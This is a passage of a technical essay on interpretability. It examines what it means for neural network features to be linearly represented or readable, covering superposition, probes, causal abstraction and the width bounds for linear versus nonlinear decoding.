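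Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For example, the text "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ana". A simple algorithm computes one variable, whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other name. To test a network for this algorithm, a researcher looks for an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector so that some of its coordinates hold the variable. The researcher replaces those coordinates with the ones from another text, converts the vector back, and lets the network finish. If the other text has a different value of the variable, the answer should switch to "Ben". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

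Sutter and colleagues prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
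- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, the map can work like a lookup table. It can identify from the activations which inputs went into a swap and send the result to whatever vector makes the network give the required answer. The algorithm's steps are then in the map, and the network may not perform them at all.

The theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it works on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps and tested them on held-out examples. In the name task, these maps reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights, which could not do the task and so did not meet the theorem's last assumption. On a 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy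 rose roughly along with the model's own and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained. In a different task, though, even a nonlinear map's accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that simply copied part of the input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

This definition therefore depends heavily on the limit to linear maps, which can be justified in two ways. One is that linear decoders are simple, so a probe's success reflects the network more and the decoder less. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity scores support this, but simplicity is a matter of degree. They also found that a probe with a hidden layer of 10 units had a selectivity of 16.6, compared with 4.5 for one with 1,000 units. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy.

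Simplicity doesn't single out hyperplanes either. Cover showed that the same count holds for other boundaries whose equations are linear in their adjustable weights, with a capacity of two points per weight. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane with a constant term has 4,097 weights and a sphere has 4,098, so their capacities are 8,194 and 8,196 points. By this measure, a probe that tests whether an activation vector lies inside a given sphere is about as simple as a linear probe.

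The other justification is that the network itself applies linear maps. Every neuron and every attention matrix starts by computing dot products, not distances to the center of a sphere. Alain and Bengio gave a similar reason for using linear probes in 2016. The last layer of their networks was a linear classifier, so a probe on an earlier layer measured how close the information was to a form the last layer could use.

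This second reason explains why hyperplanes are special, but it applies only to directions that the network's own weights read. A fitted probe shows that a useful direction exists, but doesn't show that the weights read it. In BERT's last layer, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet removing the direction it used did not make BERT's word predictions worse.

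## Linear as a claim about what later layers read

The third meaning of "linear" depends on what the network's own later layers read, rather than on a probe that researchers add, such as the one for phrase boundaries in BERT. In this sense, cat is a linear feature of a layer if later layers obtain it through a read-off, which is a dot product with that layer's activation vector, plus a constant if needed.

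### The argument from architecture

The case for this definition has three premises:

1. The first thing a layer does with the residual stream is linear. Every neuron, query, key and value starts with dot products.
2. A layer can use a variable in its next step only if those dot products can separate it from everything else in the stream.
3. The word "linear" should tell us something about how the network computes.

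If all three hold, "linear" should describe how later layers obtain a variable, not how earlier layers stored it.

Elhage and colleagues already relied on the first two premises when they listed, as one benefit of linear storage, that the next layer can easily select a feature. The argument above makes this benefit the definition of a linear feature. Garg and colleagues instead treat storage and accessibility as two separate parts of the linear representation hypothesis.

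The second premise needs care. In the cat and happy example, a neuron with the input vector (1, 0) received 5, the sum of the two features. That sum may be enough if the network only has to detect whether a text is about cats *or* happy. Every neuron's input is a dot product, so any variable a neuron obtains, including cat plus happy, is linear by construction. The linearity of that sum is therefore no evidence for the claim. The claim can only be wrong if someone names the variable in advance and then checks whether a dot product returns it.

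In interpretability, the idea goes back at least to 2024. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Kaarel Hänni, Jake Mendel, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lawrence Chan point out that a network may not be able to use a feature easily even if a hyperplane separates the inputs that have it from those that don't. They wanted a definition better suited to reasoning about computation. The neuroscientists DiCarlo and Cox had a similar idea in 2007. In *Untangling Invariant Object Recognition*, they described object recognition as the brain transforming visual information until a weighted sum of neurons' responses can tell objects apart. A weighted sum is roughly what a downstream neuron can compute.

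### Three definitions of a readable feature

Hänni and colleagues compare three definitions for yes-or-no features, whose value is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent:

- A feature is *separable* if a hyperplane divides the inputs that have it from the rest.
- A feature is *readable within error ε* if some read-off lands within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input.
- A set of features is *readable through a ReLU* if a layer with one ReLU neuron per feature returns their values with a small squared error, added up over the features and averaged over the inputs.

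They adopt the second definition and attribute the third to *Toy Models of Superposition* and later work on sparse autoencoders. The pentagon of five features shows how these two definitions differ. With one feature active, the ReLU reduced the largest error from 0.81 to 0.31.

However, a network in superposition may not have a layer with one neuron per feature. An average can also hide serious errors. If a feature is present in one text out of 10,000 and the layer always returns zero for it, the average squared error rises by only 0.0001. The second definition rules out such a layer because it applies to every input.

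### Why the size of the error matters

Suppose the reading for cat lies between 0 and 0.99 when the feature is absent and between 1 and 2 when it is present, and the same is true of question. Both features are separable. But if a neuron has to detect questions about cats by adding the two readings, the sum can be as low as 1 + 1 = 2 when both features are present and as high as 2 + 0.99 = 2.99 when only cat is present, so no threshold on the sum can reliably tell the two cases apart.

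If every reading is instead within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the sum is at least 1.8 when both features are present and at most 1.2 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.5 works. Two neurons can even remove the error entirely. If s is the sum of the readings,

(ReLU(s − 1.2) − ReLU(s − 1.8)) / 0.6

is exactly 1 for questions about cats and exactly 0 for everything else.

Extra neurons could also make the less precise readings usable. For a reading r, 100 × (ReLU(r − 0.99) − ReLU(r − 1)) is 0 when the feature is absent and 1 when it is present. But this amplifies small errors up to a hundredfold, so interference of 0.01 from another feature could change the output from 0 to 1.

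Hänni and colleagues state two general results about this. The first concerns all activation vectors with two coordinates between −1 and 1. One feature is present when the first coordinate is positive, and the other when the second is. Both features are separable, but they claim that no MLP layer of any width makes their AND separable, because a layer's output cannot change arbitrarily fast at the boundary.

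This example doesn't support a claim that strong. The smaller of the two coordinates is positive exactly when both features are present, and a layer can compute it with four ReLU neurons because it equals (a + b − |a − b|)/2. The reasoning does show that no layer can make the AND readable with an error below one half. Two almost identical activation vectors can lie on opposite sides of the boundary, and the layer would have to return nearly 0 for one and nearly 1 for the other.

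The second result is that if two features are readable within a small error, a layer with two neurons, one reading each feature, makes their AND and OR readable within some error. Half the sum of the two values, minus 0.25, approximates the AND. It equals 0.75 when both features are present and 0.25 or −0.25 otherwise. This error of 0.25 is too large for much further computation. For example, a network might have to count how many of two pairs are complete, cat with question and French with poem. Adding the two AND readings gives half the number of features present, minus a half. A question about cats and a question in French would both get 0.5, although only the first completes a pair. According to the paper, a wider layer can make the AND as accurate as the features it started from.

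### Computing every AND at once

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer can compute the AND of every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs, if only a few features are present at a time. The obvious method gives each pair its own neuron, which adds the two values, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A thousand features would then need 499,500 neurons.

In their construction, each neuron adds up the values of a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is zero unless at least two features in its subset are present. The next layer computes the AND of cat and question by averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

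Suppose there are five such neurons, and one of them also reads happy. If a happy text about cats is not a question, that neuron wrongly outputs 1 and the other four output 0, so the average is 0.2 instead of 0. If it is a question, that neuron outputs 2 and the other four output 1, so the average is 1.2 instead of 1. With more neurons, a smaller share of them has such errors. For a given number of active features, the number of neurons the layer needs is proportional to 1/ε² times a power of the logarithm of the number of features.

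No neuron in this layer isolates the cat feature, so the argument's second premise cannot mean that every useful variable has its own neuron. Each neuron needs a clean sum of the features in its subset, and the next layer needs a clean average of the neurons' outputs.

Clean sums are harder to get when the input features are in superposition. A neuron's input vector is then the sum of the read vectors of all the features in its subset, so their errors add up, even for absent features. The paper is inconsistent about how many neurons this requires for m features, giving roughly m^(2/3) in its abstract but roughly √m in the corresponding theorem. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons or 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors.

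A rough count for this construction supports the larger number. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 neurons, each neuron would read about 1% of the million features, or 10,000. A single active feature typically changes each of these readings by about 0.01. Since the errors have random signs, their sum is about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, which is enough to make a neuron respond when it shouldn't. A million features is therefore about the limit for this width.

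Errors also build up across layers, because each layer's errors carry into the next layer's input. To prevent this, Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers. Each of these layers reads every feature, writes it as a pattern of 1s and −1s on a random set of neurons, and rounds each neuron's value to the nearest whole number. The rounding works as long as the accumulated error on a neuron is below one third. With a correction layer after every step, a network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can imitate a logical circuit with m features per layer, using twice as many layers as the circuit. This holds for almost all inputs on which few of the circuit's features are active.

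These results describe what happens as networks grow very large and cover only yes-or-no features that are rarely active. The paper warns that its way of looking at neural networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

### What trained networks learn

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes what weights can implement from what a trained model has learned, and illustrates the difference with a dispute about a small network. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 rarely active features. It did better than expected for a network that handled 50 features and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition.

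Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found a different explanation. A residual connection in effect mixed a little of the other features into each target, and the network used this. Without the mixing, the advantage disappeared, even when they fine-tuned a model that had been trained with it.

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed the measure of error from the square to the fourth power. An error of 1 then adds 16 times as much to the loss as an error of 0.5, instead of 4 times as much, so ignoring half the features is penalized more heavily. With the squared error, the network computed half of the 100 features well and ignored the rest, but with the fourth power it computed all of them about equally well. Each feature activated its own combination of five to seven neurons,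 and the output weights recovered it from roughly the same neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes this recovery as a linear readout. The read vectors here are the network's own weights, so they can't pick out something the network doesn't use, as a probe could.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the resemblance to the random subsets of the universal-AND construction "suggestive rather than exact", partly because their network computes ReLUs of continuous values instead of ANDs. The network also has only one hidden layer, and it learned this solution only after a change to the training objective. Language models train on next-token prediction, not on either of these errors. The survey concludes that further tasks and objectives are needed to find out how widely networks learn such codes.

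Evidence from language models is less direct. Hänni and colleagues cite an experiment on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing an activation vector barely affected the output. They consider this weak evidence that the model corrects small errors. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since reported signs of error correction for specific features in large language models.

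### Radius and area

The accuracy of a read-off can depend on the set of inputs even when no other feature interferes. For example, suppose a model stores the radius r of a circle, and a later calculation needs the area, πr². A read-off of the radius can return only a multiple of r plus a constant.

For circles with radius 1, 2 or 3, r² is 1, 4 or 9. The line with the smallest maximum error is 4r − 3.5, which gives 0.5, 4.5 and 8.5, so it is off by 0.5 each time. On any line, the values at 1 and 3 add up to twice the value at 2, while 1 + 9 exceeds 2 × 4 by 2. The sizes of the errors at 1 and 3, plus twice the size of the error at 2, must therefore total at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. For the area, πr², any line is off by at least 0.5π, or about 1.57, for at least one of the circles.

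But if the circles only ever have radius 1 or 2, 3r − 2 equals r². A linear function of the same stored number therefore gives the area exactly on one set of inputs but not on the other. A model trained only on the two smaller circles could use the area without any nonlinear step, but it would get the third circle's area wrong. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim about linear representation specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the input distribution.

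The accuracy a read-off needs also depends on the later calculation. If that calculation depends only on whether the area is greater than 20, the model can check whether the radius is greater than about 2.5, without reading the area.

If one more neuron, in the next layer, adds ReLU(r − 2) to the stream, then 3r − 2 + 2 × ReLU(r − 2) equals r² for all three circles, with radii 1, 2 and 3. The area is then readable after this layer but not before it. This gives "compute" a useful meaning even though no layer adds information about the input. On the access view, a network has computed a variable once a read-off can return it accurately.

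### Normalisation, attention and deeper layers

A layer normalises the activation vector before taking any dot products, so the first premise is not quite true. For the text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 3, cat's reading after RMSNorm was 0.485. If the happy value were 0, the activation vector would be (2, 0) and cat's reading would be about 1.41, almost three times as large, even though cat's value is still 2.

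One reply is to apply the definition to the normalised vector, because this is what the weights receive. Normalisation also never changes the sign of a dot product, so it doesn't affect tests of whether one feature is stronger than another, though it may affect comparisons with a fixed threshold. The problem should be smaller in a large model if many features contribute to each vector and its length varies little between texts, but this has to be tested. Hänni and colleagues had to assume nearly equal lengths for one of their proofs, and they designed a separate small network to make the lengths nearly equal.

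Attention scores are another exception, since they multiply two readings. Suppose a head's query reads the question feature at the current position and its key reads the cat feature at an earlier one. If the question value is 4 and the cat value is 2, the score is 8. Each factor is still a reading, and for a given current position, the head applies the same read vector to all earlier positions. The argument still works if one accepts that this read vector changes with the text.

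The softmax also complicates this definition, because attention depends mostly on which position gets the highest score, not on whether the score is accurate. In the weekday circle, no single dot product could isolate Tuesday, but a head could still pick out the position with Tuesday. It would give that position a score of 1 and a position with Monday a score of 0.62. If the head's weights multiply these scores by 20, the softmax gives the Tuesday position nearly 2,000 times as much weight as the Monday position.

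This works only if each position holds at most one day. A position with both Monday and Wednesday would score 0.62 + 0.62 = 1.24, which is higher than the score for Tuesday itself. The error allowed in a reading therefore depends on which component does the reading and which features occur together, so using a single ε for the whole network is a simplification.

Finally, a network may hold information that the next layer cannot use but several layers together can extract. The area was such a variable before the extra neuron. The access view implies that these variables are nonlinear at first and become linear at a later layer. This is consistent, but a complete list of the linear features at one layer may then leave out information that affects the output. Hänni and colleagues accept that fully explaining a network might require some nonlinear features.

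### Possible readers and actual readers

The hardest objection comes from a theorem in the same paper. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable within a small error. The layer is untrained. Its weights come from a normal distribution, and it has no constants.

Four neurons are enough to show why. Each neuron in the table multiplies the values of cat and question by its weights, adds the results, and applies a ReLU. The read-off adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights have the same sign, subtracts the others, and halves the total.

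| Weights for cat and question | Sign in the read-off | Output, cat only | Output, question only | Output, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | + | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | − | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Result of the read-off | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-off returns the AND exactly. A wide random layer contains all four sign combinations in about equal numbers for every pair of features. The weights differ in size and other active features add noise, but averaging over many neurons makes both effects small.

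After such a layer, a thousand features have 499,500 readable ANDs. If the next layer has 16,384 neurons, it can have a separate neuron for at most about 3% of them, and it may not use any. Hänni and colleagues infer that a probe may detect concepts that play no part in later computation, even if the direction it finds explains a large share of the variance. They suggest that this could account for Sam Marks's (2024) finding that probes on language models could detect the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features, meaning that exactly one of the two is present. The XOR of cat and question is cat plus question minus twice their AND, so it is readable whenever those three are. Because a model may not use everything a probe can read, they also advise caution about how many of the features found by sparse autoencoders it uses.

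The access view therefore has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is the claim that an accurate read vector exists. The strong form is the claim that the network's later weights obtain the feature this way and that its value then affects what the network does. The definition Hänni and colleagues prefer, readability within error ε, is weak. Garg and colleagues use the same condition for linear accessibility, and a researcher with a good enough probe could satisfy it on a random network. DiCarlo and Cox's weighted sum is also weak, because it is only a sum that a downstream neuron could compute.

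The argument from architecture, even if sound, shows only that a layer needs accurate readings to use a variable in one step, not that it uses whatever it could read accurately. So the weak form improves on separability by requiring accuracy, but only the strong form is a claim about the network's later computation.

Philosophers have drawn a similar distinction. In Ruth Millikan's theory of representation, set out in *Biosemantics* (1989) and other works, what a state represents depends on the system that consumes it, not just on what the state correlates with. Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) applies criteria of this kind to language models. Two of its criteria are that a state carries information about a property and that the model uses that information for its task. A random layer's ANDs would meet the first but not the second.

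The strong form is hard to check because one can't simply look for the read vector among the weights. In the universal-AND layer, each neuron's input vector was a sum of many read vectors, so no neuron's input vector matched the read vector for cat. Showing that some combination of the neurons' input vectors gives the read vector isn't enough either. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 neurons per MLP, the input vectors will normally span the whole space, so every possible read vector is a combination of them, including one for a feature that the model ignores.

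An attention head's weights are more informative than an MLP's. A query matrix with 128 directions can obtain a feature accurately only if one of the feature's read vectors lies in or near the span of those directions. To get evidence that an MLP uses a feature, we have to change the feature's value in the activations and measure how the neurons and the network's output respond.

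## Does linear storage guarantee linear readability?

Linear storage doesn't guarantee that an accurate read vector exists, let alone that the network uses one. Three features in a plane are enough to show why.

### Three features at 120 degrees

Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores three yes-or-no features, A, B and C. Their write vectors have length one and lie 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Storage is perfectly linear, because the activation vector is the sum of the write vectors of whichever features are present. Any two of the write vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so reading each feature with its own write vector gives these results:

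| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct values are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one, so some readings are off by 1. If at most two features are present at a time, the best read-off for A multiplies the reading in the table by two thirds and adds one third. This only reduces the worst error to one third.

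A threshold of 0.25 does much better, recovering exactly which features are present when there are at most two. In those cases, the present features read at least 0.5 and the absent ones at most 0. When all three are present, the write vectors cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart.

The threshold returns only yes or no, but another nonlinear decoder can recover graded values. If A has the value 2, B has 3 and C has 0, the readings are 0.5, 2 and −2.5. Subtracting the lowest reading from all three and dividing by 1.5 gives 2, 3 and 0. Adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change the activation vector, so (3, 4, 1) and (4, 5, 2) would produce the same vector as (2, 3, 0). The decoder always returns the list whose lowest value is 0, which is correct as long as no value is negative and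 at least one feature is absent. No read vector can do this, because taking the lowest of several numbers isn't a linear operation.

### The width that each decoder needs

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a small number of linear measurements. Garg and colleagues use it to study how many features a layer can hold. They write the m feature values as a list z, with every value between −1 and 1 and at most k nonzero. The columns of a matrix A are the write vectors, so the activation vector is Az. The columns of a second matrix B are the read vectors, so the readings are BᵀAz. They ask how many dimensions d the layer needs for every reading to be within ε of the correct feature value on every such list.

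With nonlinear decoding, the answer has been known since 2006. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough, and the decoder recovers every value exactly. Among all the lists that would produce the activation vector, it chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. (In the 120-degree example, the same rule picks (2, 3, 0) if negative values are ruled out.)

For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that a width of order k² log m is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) × log(m/k) is necessary. The table shows how these expressions grow, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

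| | k = 10, a million features | k = 20, a million features | k = 10, a billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoding, enough | 115 | 216 | 184 |
| Linear decoding, necessary | 500 | 1,440 | 800 |
| Linear decoding, enough | 1,380 | 5,530 | 2,070 |

A thousand times as many features requires less than twice the width in every row, so linear reading is compatible with a great deal of superposition. Width grows much faster with the number of active features, k. Doubling k roughly doubles the width for nonlinear decoding and quadruples the sufficient width for linear decoding.

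### Where the k² comes from

Garg and colleagues show that k² log m is enough by filling the write vectors with random entries of 1/√d and −1/√d and using the same vectors for reading. Every vector then has length one, and the dot product of two different vectors is an average of d random signs, typically about 1/√d. Interference from k active features stays below ε if each of these dot products is below ε/k. Making the dot products k times smaller requires k² times as many dimensions. The factor log m arises because the bound must hold for every pair of features, and the chance that a given pair exceeds it falls exponentially with d.

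The proof requires 4k² ln m / ε² dimensions. For ten active features out of a million, that is about 22,100 dimensions if readings may be off by 0.5. If they may be off by only 0.1, it is about 553,000, more than half the number of features.

The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of write and read vectors. Garg and colleagues consider the m-by-m matrix of dot products between each read vector and each write vector. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d because all the readings come from the same d numbers. Noga Alon proved that a matrix like this must have some sizeable off-diagonal entries unless its rank is high. So if d is too small, some pair of features interferes by more than ε/k.

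One such pair isn't enough for a contradiction, so the proof applies the theorem to every group of m/(4k + 1) features and finds an interfering pair in each. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are so many such pairs that at least one feature has 2k others interfering with its reading. At least k of these push the reading in the same direction. A text that contains exactly k features that push the same way moves the reading by more than ε, even though the feature being read is absent.

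These results concern only whether read vectors exist, and the random construction has no later layer that could use them. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer can compute only as many dot products as it has neurons, and suggest that layers therefore do more than extract features one by one.

Linear readability doesn't require linear storage either. Suppose a layer stores each value x as (x, x²), so 2 becomes (2, 4) and 3 becomes (3, 9). The read vector (1, 0) returns x exactly, even though doubling x doesn't double the stored vector. Garg and colleagues leave open what such nonlinear storage could achieve in general.

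### Adding a constant and an activation function

Garg and colleagues show that the k² lower bound also applies to real neurons, which add a constant and apply a nonlinear function, even though a threshold was enough to fix the 120-degree example. For yes-or-no features, they require only that the dot product exceed some threshold when the feature is present and stay at or below it otherwise. The lower bound is of the same order as before, provided that k is less than √m.

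An increasing activation function can't improve on this. If its output is positive exactly when the feature is present, the dot product it takes as input must already separate the two cases. So although a threshold can fix many individual errors, it doesn't change how the required width grows.

This result covers decoders with one neuron per feature, whereas the decoder that subtracted the lowest of three readings combined several. Garg and colleagues name two-layer decoders as future work.

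### Worst cases and typical texts

The k² cost comes from a text whose active features all push one reading in the same direction, and such a text may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features, draws the write vectors at random, and requires all m readings to be accurate with high probability. Without noise, it is enough to have

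d = (2k/ε²) × ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For ten active features out of a million, errors up to 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this gives about 1,530 dimensions instead of 22,100. Interference with random signs mostly cancels, so it grows with √k instead of k.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a million yes-or-no features and random write vectors, a rough calculation shows that each active feature changes another feature's reading by about 1/64. With ten active features, the typical error is 0.05, and an error of 0.5 almost never happens. With 100 active features, the typical error is 0.16, and about 690 absent features would read above 0.5, far more than the 100 that are present. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would leave about one false alarm and miss about five of the 100. One-step reading still works fairly well here, but only because every present feature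 has the value 1. If values varied between 0 and 1, the weaker features would be indistinguishable from interference.

Both calculations assume that write vectors are unrelated to which features occur together. Training may well break this assumption, as it did for the months in the Wikipedia autoencoder. Vompa calls the connection between these guarantees and language models speculative.

### Write and read vectors that point in different directions

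So far, the read vectors have mostly been copies of the write vectors, but they can also be very different. Suppose a layer with four dimensions stores two features, question and poem:

| Feature | Write vector | Read vector |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Poem | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each read vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's write vector and 0 with the other's, so both features are perfectly readable. Yet the question feature's write and read vectors are about 84 degrees apart, while the write vectors for question and poem are about 26 degrees apart. The write vectors share a large third entry where the read vectors are zero, and the read vectors share a large fourth entry where the write vectors are zero.

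Garg and colleagues prove that, with shared components like these, a width of order k² log m is still enough when all write vectors point in nearly the same direction, all read vectors point in nearly the same direction as each other, and each feature's write vector is nearly perpendicular to its read vector. Researchers often use the cosine of the angle between two write vectors to judge whether features are related or likely to interfere, but this result shows that it can be misleading.

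However, this geometry requires long vectors. If no write or read vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The vectors in the table have length √10 and zero error, so the bound is 0.1, which equals their cosine. If no vector is longer than 1 and the errors are close to zero, each feature's write and read vectors nearly coincide, and different features are nearly perpendicular. The bounds weaken quickly as the error grows, and at an error of 0.1 they allow a cosine of up to 0.55 between two write vectors.

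A long read vector amplifies any noise in the activation vector, which is some reason to expect networks to avoid extreme cases. The theorems don't establish whether training keeps read vectors short.

### Directions that steer and directions that measure

The read vectors in a language model's last step are visible in the weights, because they are the unembedding vectors. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, compare two kinds of direction at this step. They define a concept as anything about the output that can change on its own, such as male or female, or English or French.

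A measuring direction comes from the differences between the unembedding vectors of word pairs. If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", their common direction measures the concept that differs within each pair. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" equal the dot product of this direction with the final activation vector, times a positive factor.

A steering direction comes from the activation vectors of sentence pairs, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Adding it to an activation vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" but doesn't change the odds between, say, "king" and its French equivalent, "roi".

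Park and colleagues prove that a concept's steering direction has a positive dot product with that concept's measuring direction and a zero dot product with the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of it. Apart from scale, this is the condition for write and read vectors.

Park and colleagues then define a causal inner product, a generalized dot product under which independently varying concepts are perpendicular. It can be written as a matrix that turns measuring directions into steering directions. For the cat and happy vectors, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) turns the read vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) into the write vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). For LLaMA-2, they estimate the matrix from the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary and use it to build steering directions from word pairs.

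*What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* (Veitch, 2023), a talk about this work, concludes that a suitable inner product makes every notion of "linear" equivalent. This holds only for a limited set of concepts, because the proof assumes that their measuring directions form a basis, and no inner product can make more than d directions in d dimensions perpendicular to one another. The three vectors at 120 degrees therefore have no causal inner product if their features vary independently. The result also applies only to the final layer, where the unembedding is the only reader.

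Within that scope, measuring directions have an advantage over probes. If French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on maleness, while a direction built from pairs such as "king" and "roi" would not.

But perpendicular directions are weak evidence on their own, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions described in this paper and a later one on categories and hierarchies appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't.

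### Interference in released dictionaries

Interference also has a minimum that depends only on the number of features, F, and the number of dimensions, d. Borobia and colleagues, in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, call it the rank-trace floor. If each read vector has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's write vector, the average squared dot product with the other write vectors is at least

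(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For three features in two dimensions, the floor is 0.25. The vectors at 120 degrees reach it, since (−0.5)² = 0.25, so no other arrangement has less interference on average. The first dot product must be fixed at 1 because a read vector one tenth as long would pick up one tenth of the interference, but also only one tenth of its own feature.

A code can be close to this floor without any training. Borobia and colleagues tested other researchers' view that closeness to the floor is a sign that training finds efficient arrangements. For each set of write vectors, they calculated the lowest interference that any read vectors could achieve and divided it by the floor. For seven sets of random vectors, this ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005.

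They then measured 40 released matrices: 24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices from one language model. All 40 scored between 1.0055 and 1.2018, each higher than a random set of the same shape.

This excess seems to reflect what the model learned rather than the effect of fitting an autoencoder alone. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of SmolLM2-135M scored only 1.0038 to 1.0065, and those trained on the real model scored higher in all ten layers. This evidence comes from a single pair of models.

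Even a score of 1.2018 means typical interference is only about 10% above the floor. The difference is larger in the worst case. Borobia and colleagues calculated how many features must be active before some feature is guaranteed to have combinations that no hyperplane can sort correctly. The released matrices reached that point at 13 to 45 active features, 4 to 40 fewer than random vectors of the same shape.

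A low score doesn't prove that the features are arranged well. Four features with the write vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach the floor, but the first and third are indistinguishable. The measurements also use only the matrices, so a latent that never activates counts as much as one that activates often. The columns of an autoencoder's decoder are also only estimates of the model's own write vectors.

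Trained networks can also do better than random vectors. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with 200 neurons and 400 features. With the fourth-power error, a hyperplane could still separate every feature when about eight features were active, compared with about six for random vectors. With the squared error, a hyperplane could separate every feature only when one was active. The fourth-power networks' advantage over random vectors shrank as the networks grew, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400.

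### The case for nonlinear decoding

If superposition makes linear reading unreliable, researchers could read features nonlinearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) recommends sparse coding. This method first guesses the feature values and computes the activation vector those values would produce. It then adjusts the values to reduce the mismatch with the actual vector, sets small ones to zero, and repeats these steps for each input.

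They illustrate the need for it with a million features, 100 of them active. Nonlinear decoding would need about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000, while a typical model has 4,096. But both figures leave out constants, and the one for linear decoding describes the worst case. In the rough calculation above, a single threshold worked fairly well for random write vectors at this width.

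The experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues are stronger evidence. They used artificial data in which certain features never occurred together during training, and tested whether each method could still detect a feature in the new combinations. When sparse coding had the true write vectors, it was about 97% accurate at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. When it had to learn them, it beat a linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features, but fell behind with many more. Using the write vectors from a sparse autoencoder didn't solve this, because many of them pointed in substantially wrong directions.

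So the main obstacle was finding the write vectors, more than decoding with them. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), which also recommends this approach, says that compressed sensing unrealistically assumes the write vectors are known. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) adds that although the theory guarantees the features are recoverable, random write vectors don't come with a practical decoder.

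Sparse coding has shown only a small benefit on real activations so far. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, it averaged 95.8%, compared with 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. These tasks didn't include new combinations of features, where Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect sparse coding to have the largest advantage.

Vompa's results with Qwen3-4B depended on the encoder's algorithm. Replacing the model's activations with a standard sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was 0.041 with an encoder that found features one at a time and subtracted each from the activation vector, but 0.132 with one that revised all its estimates together 16 times.

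These experiments concern what a researcher can recover from a layer. The network's next layer can only compute dot products and apply a nonlinear function, so it can't run an iterative solver, but several layers together could. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement algorithms of this kind, and argues that language models could store features too densely for any single read-off to recover. Each round of such an algorithm would still begin with dot products, and a feature decoded this way would become linearly readable only at a later layer, like the area of the circle. Vompa leaves open how much language models rely on linear readability.

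## Do trained networks read their variables linearly?

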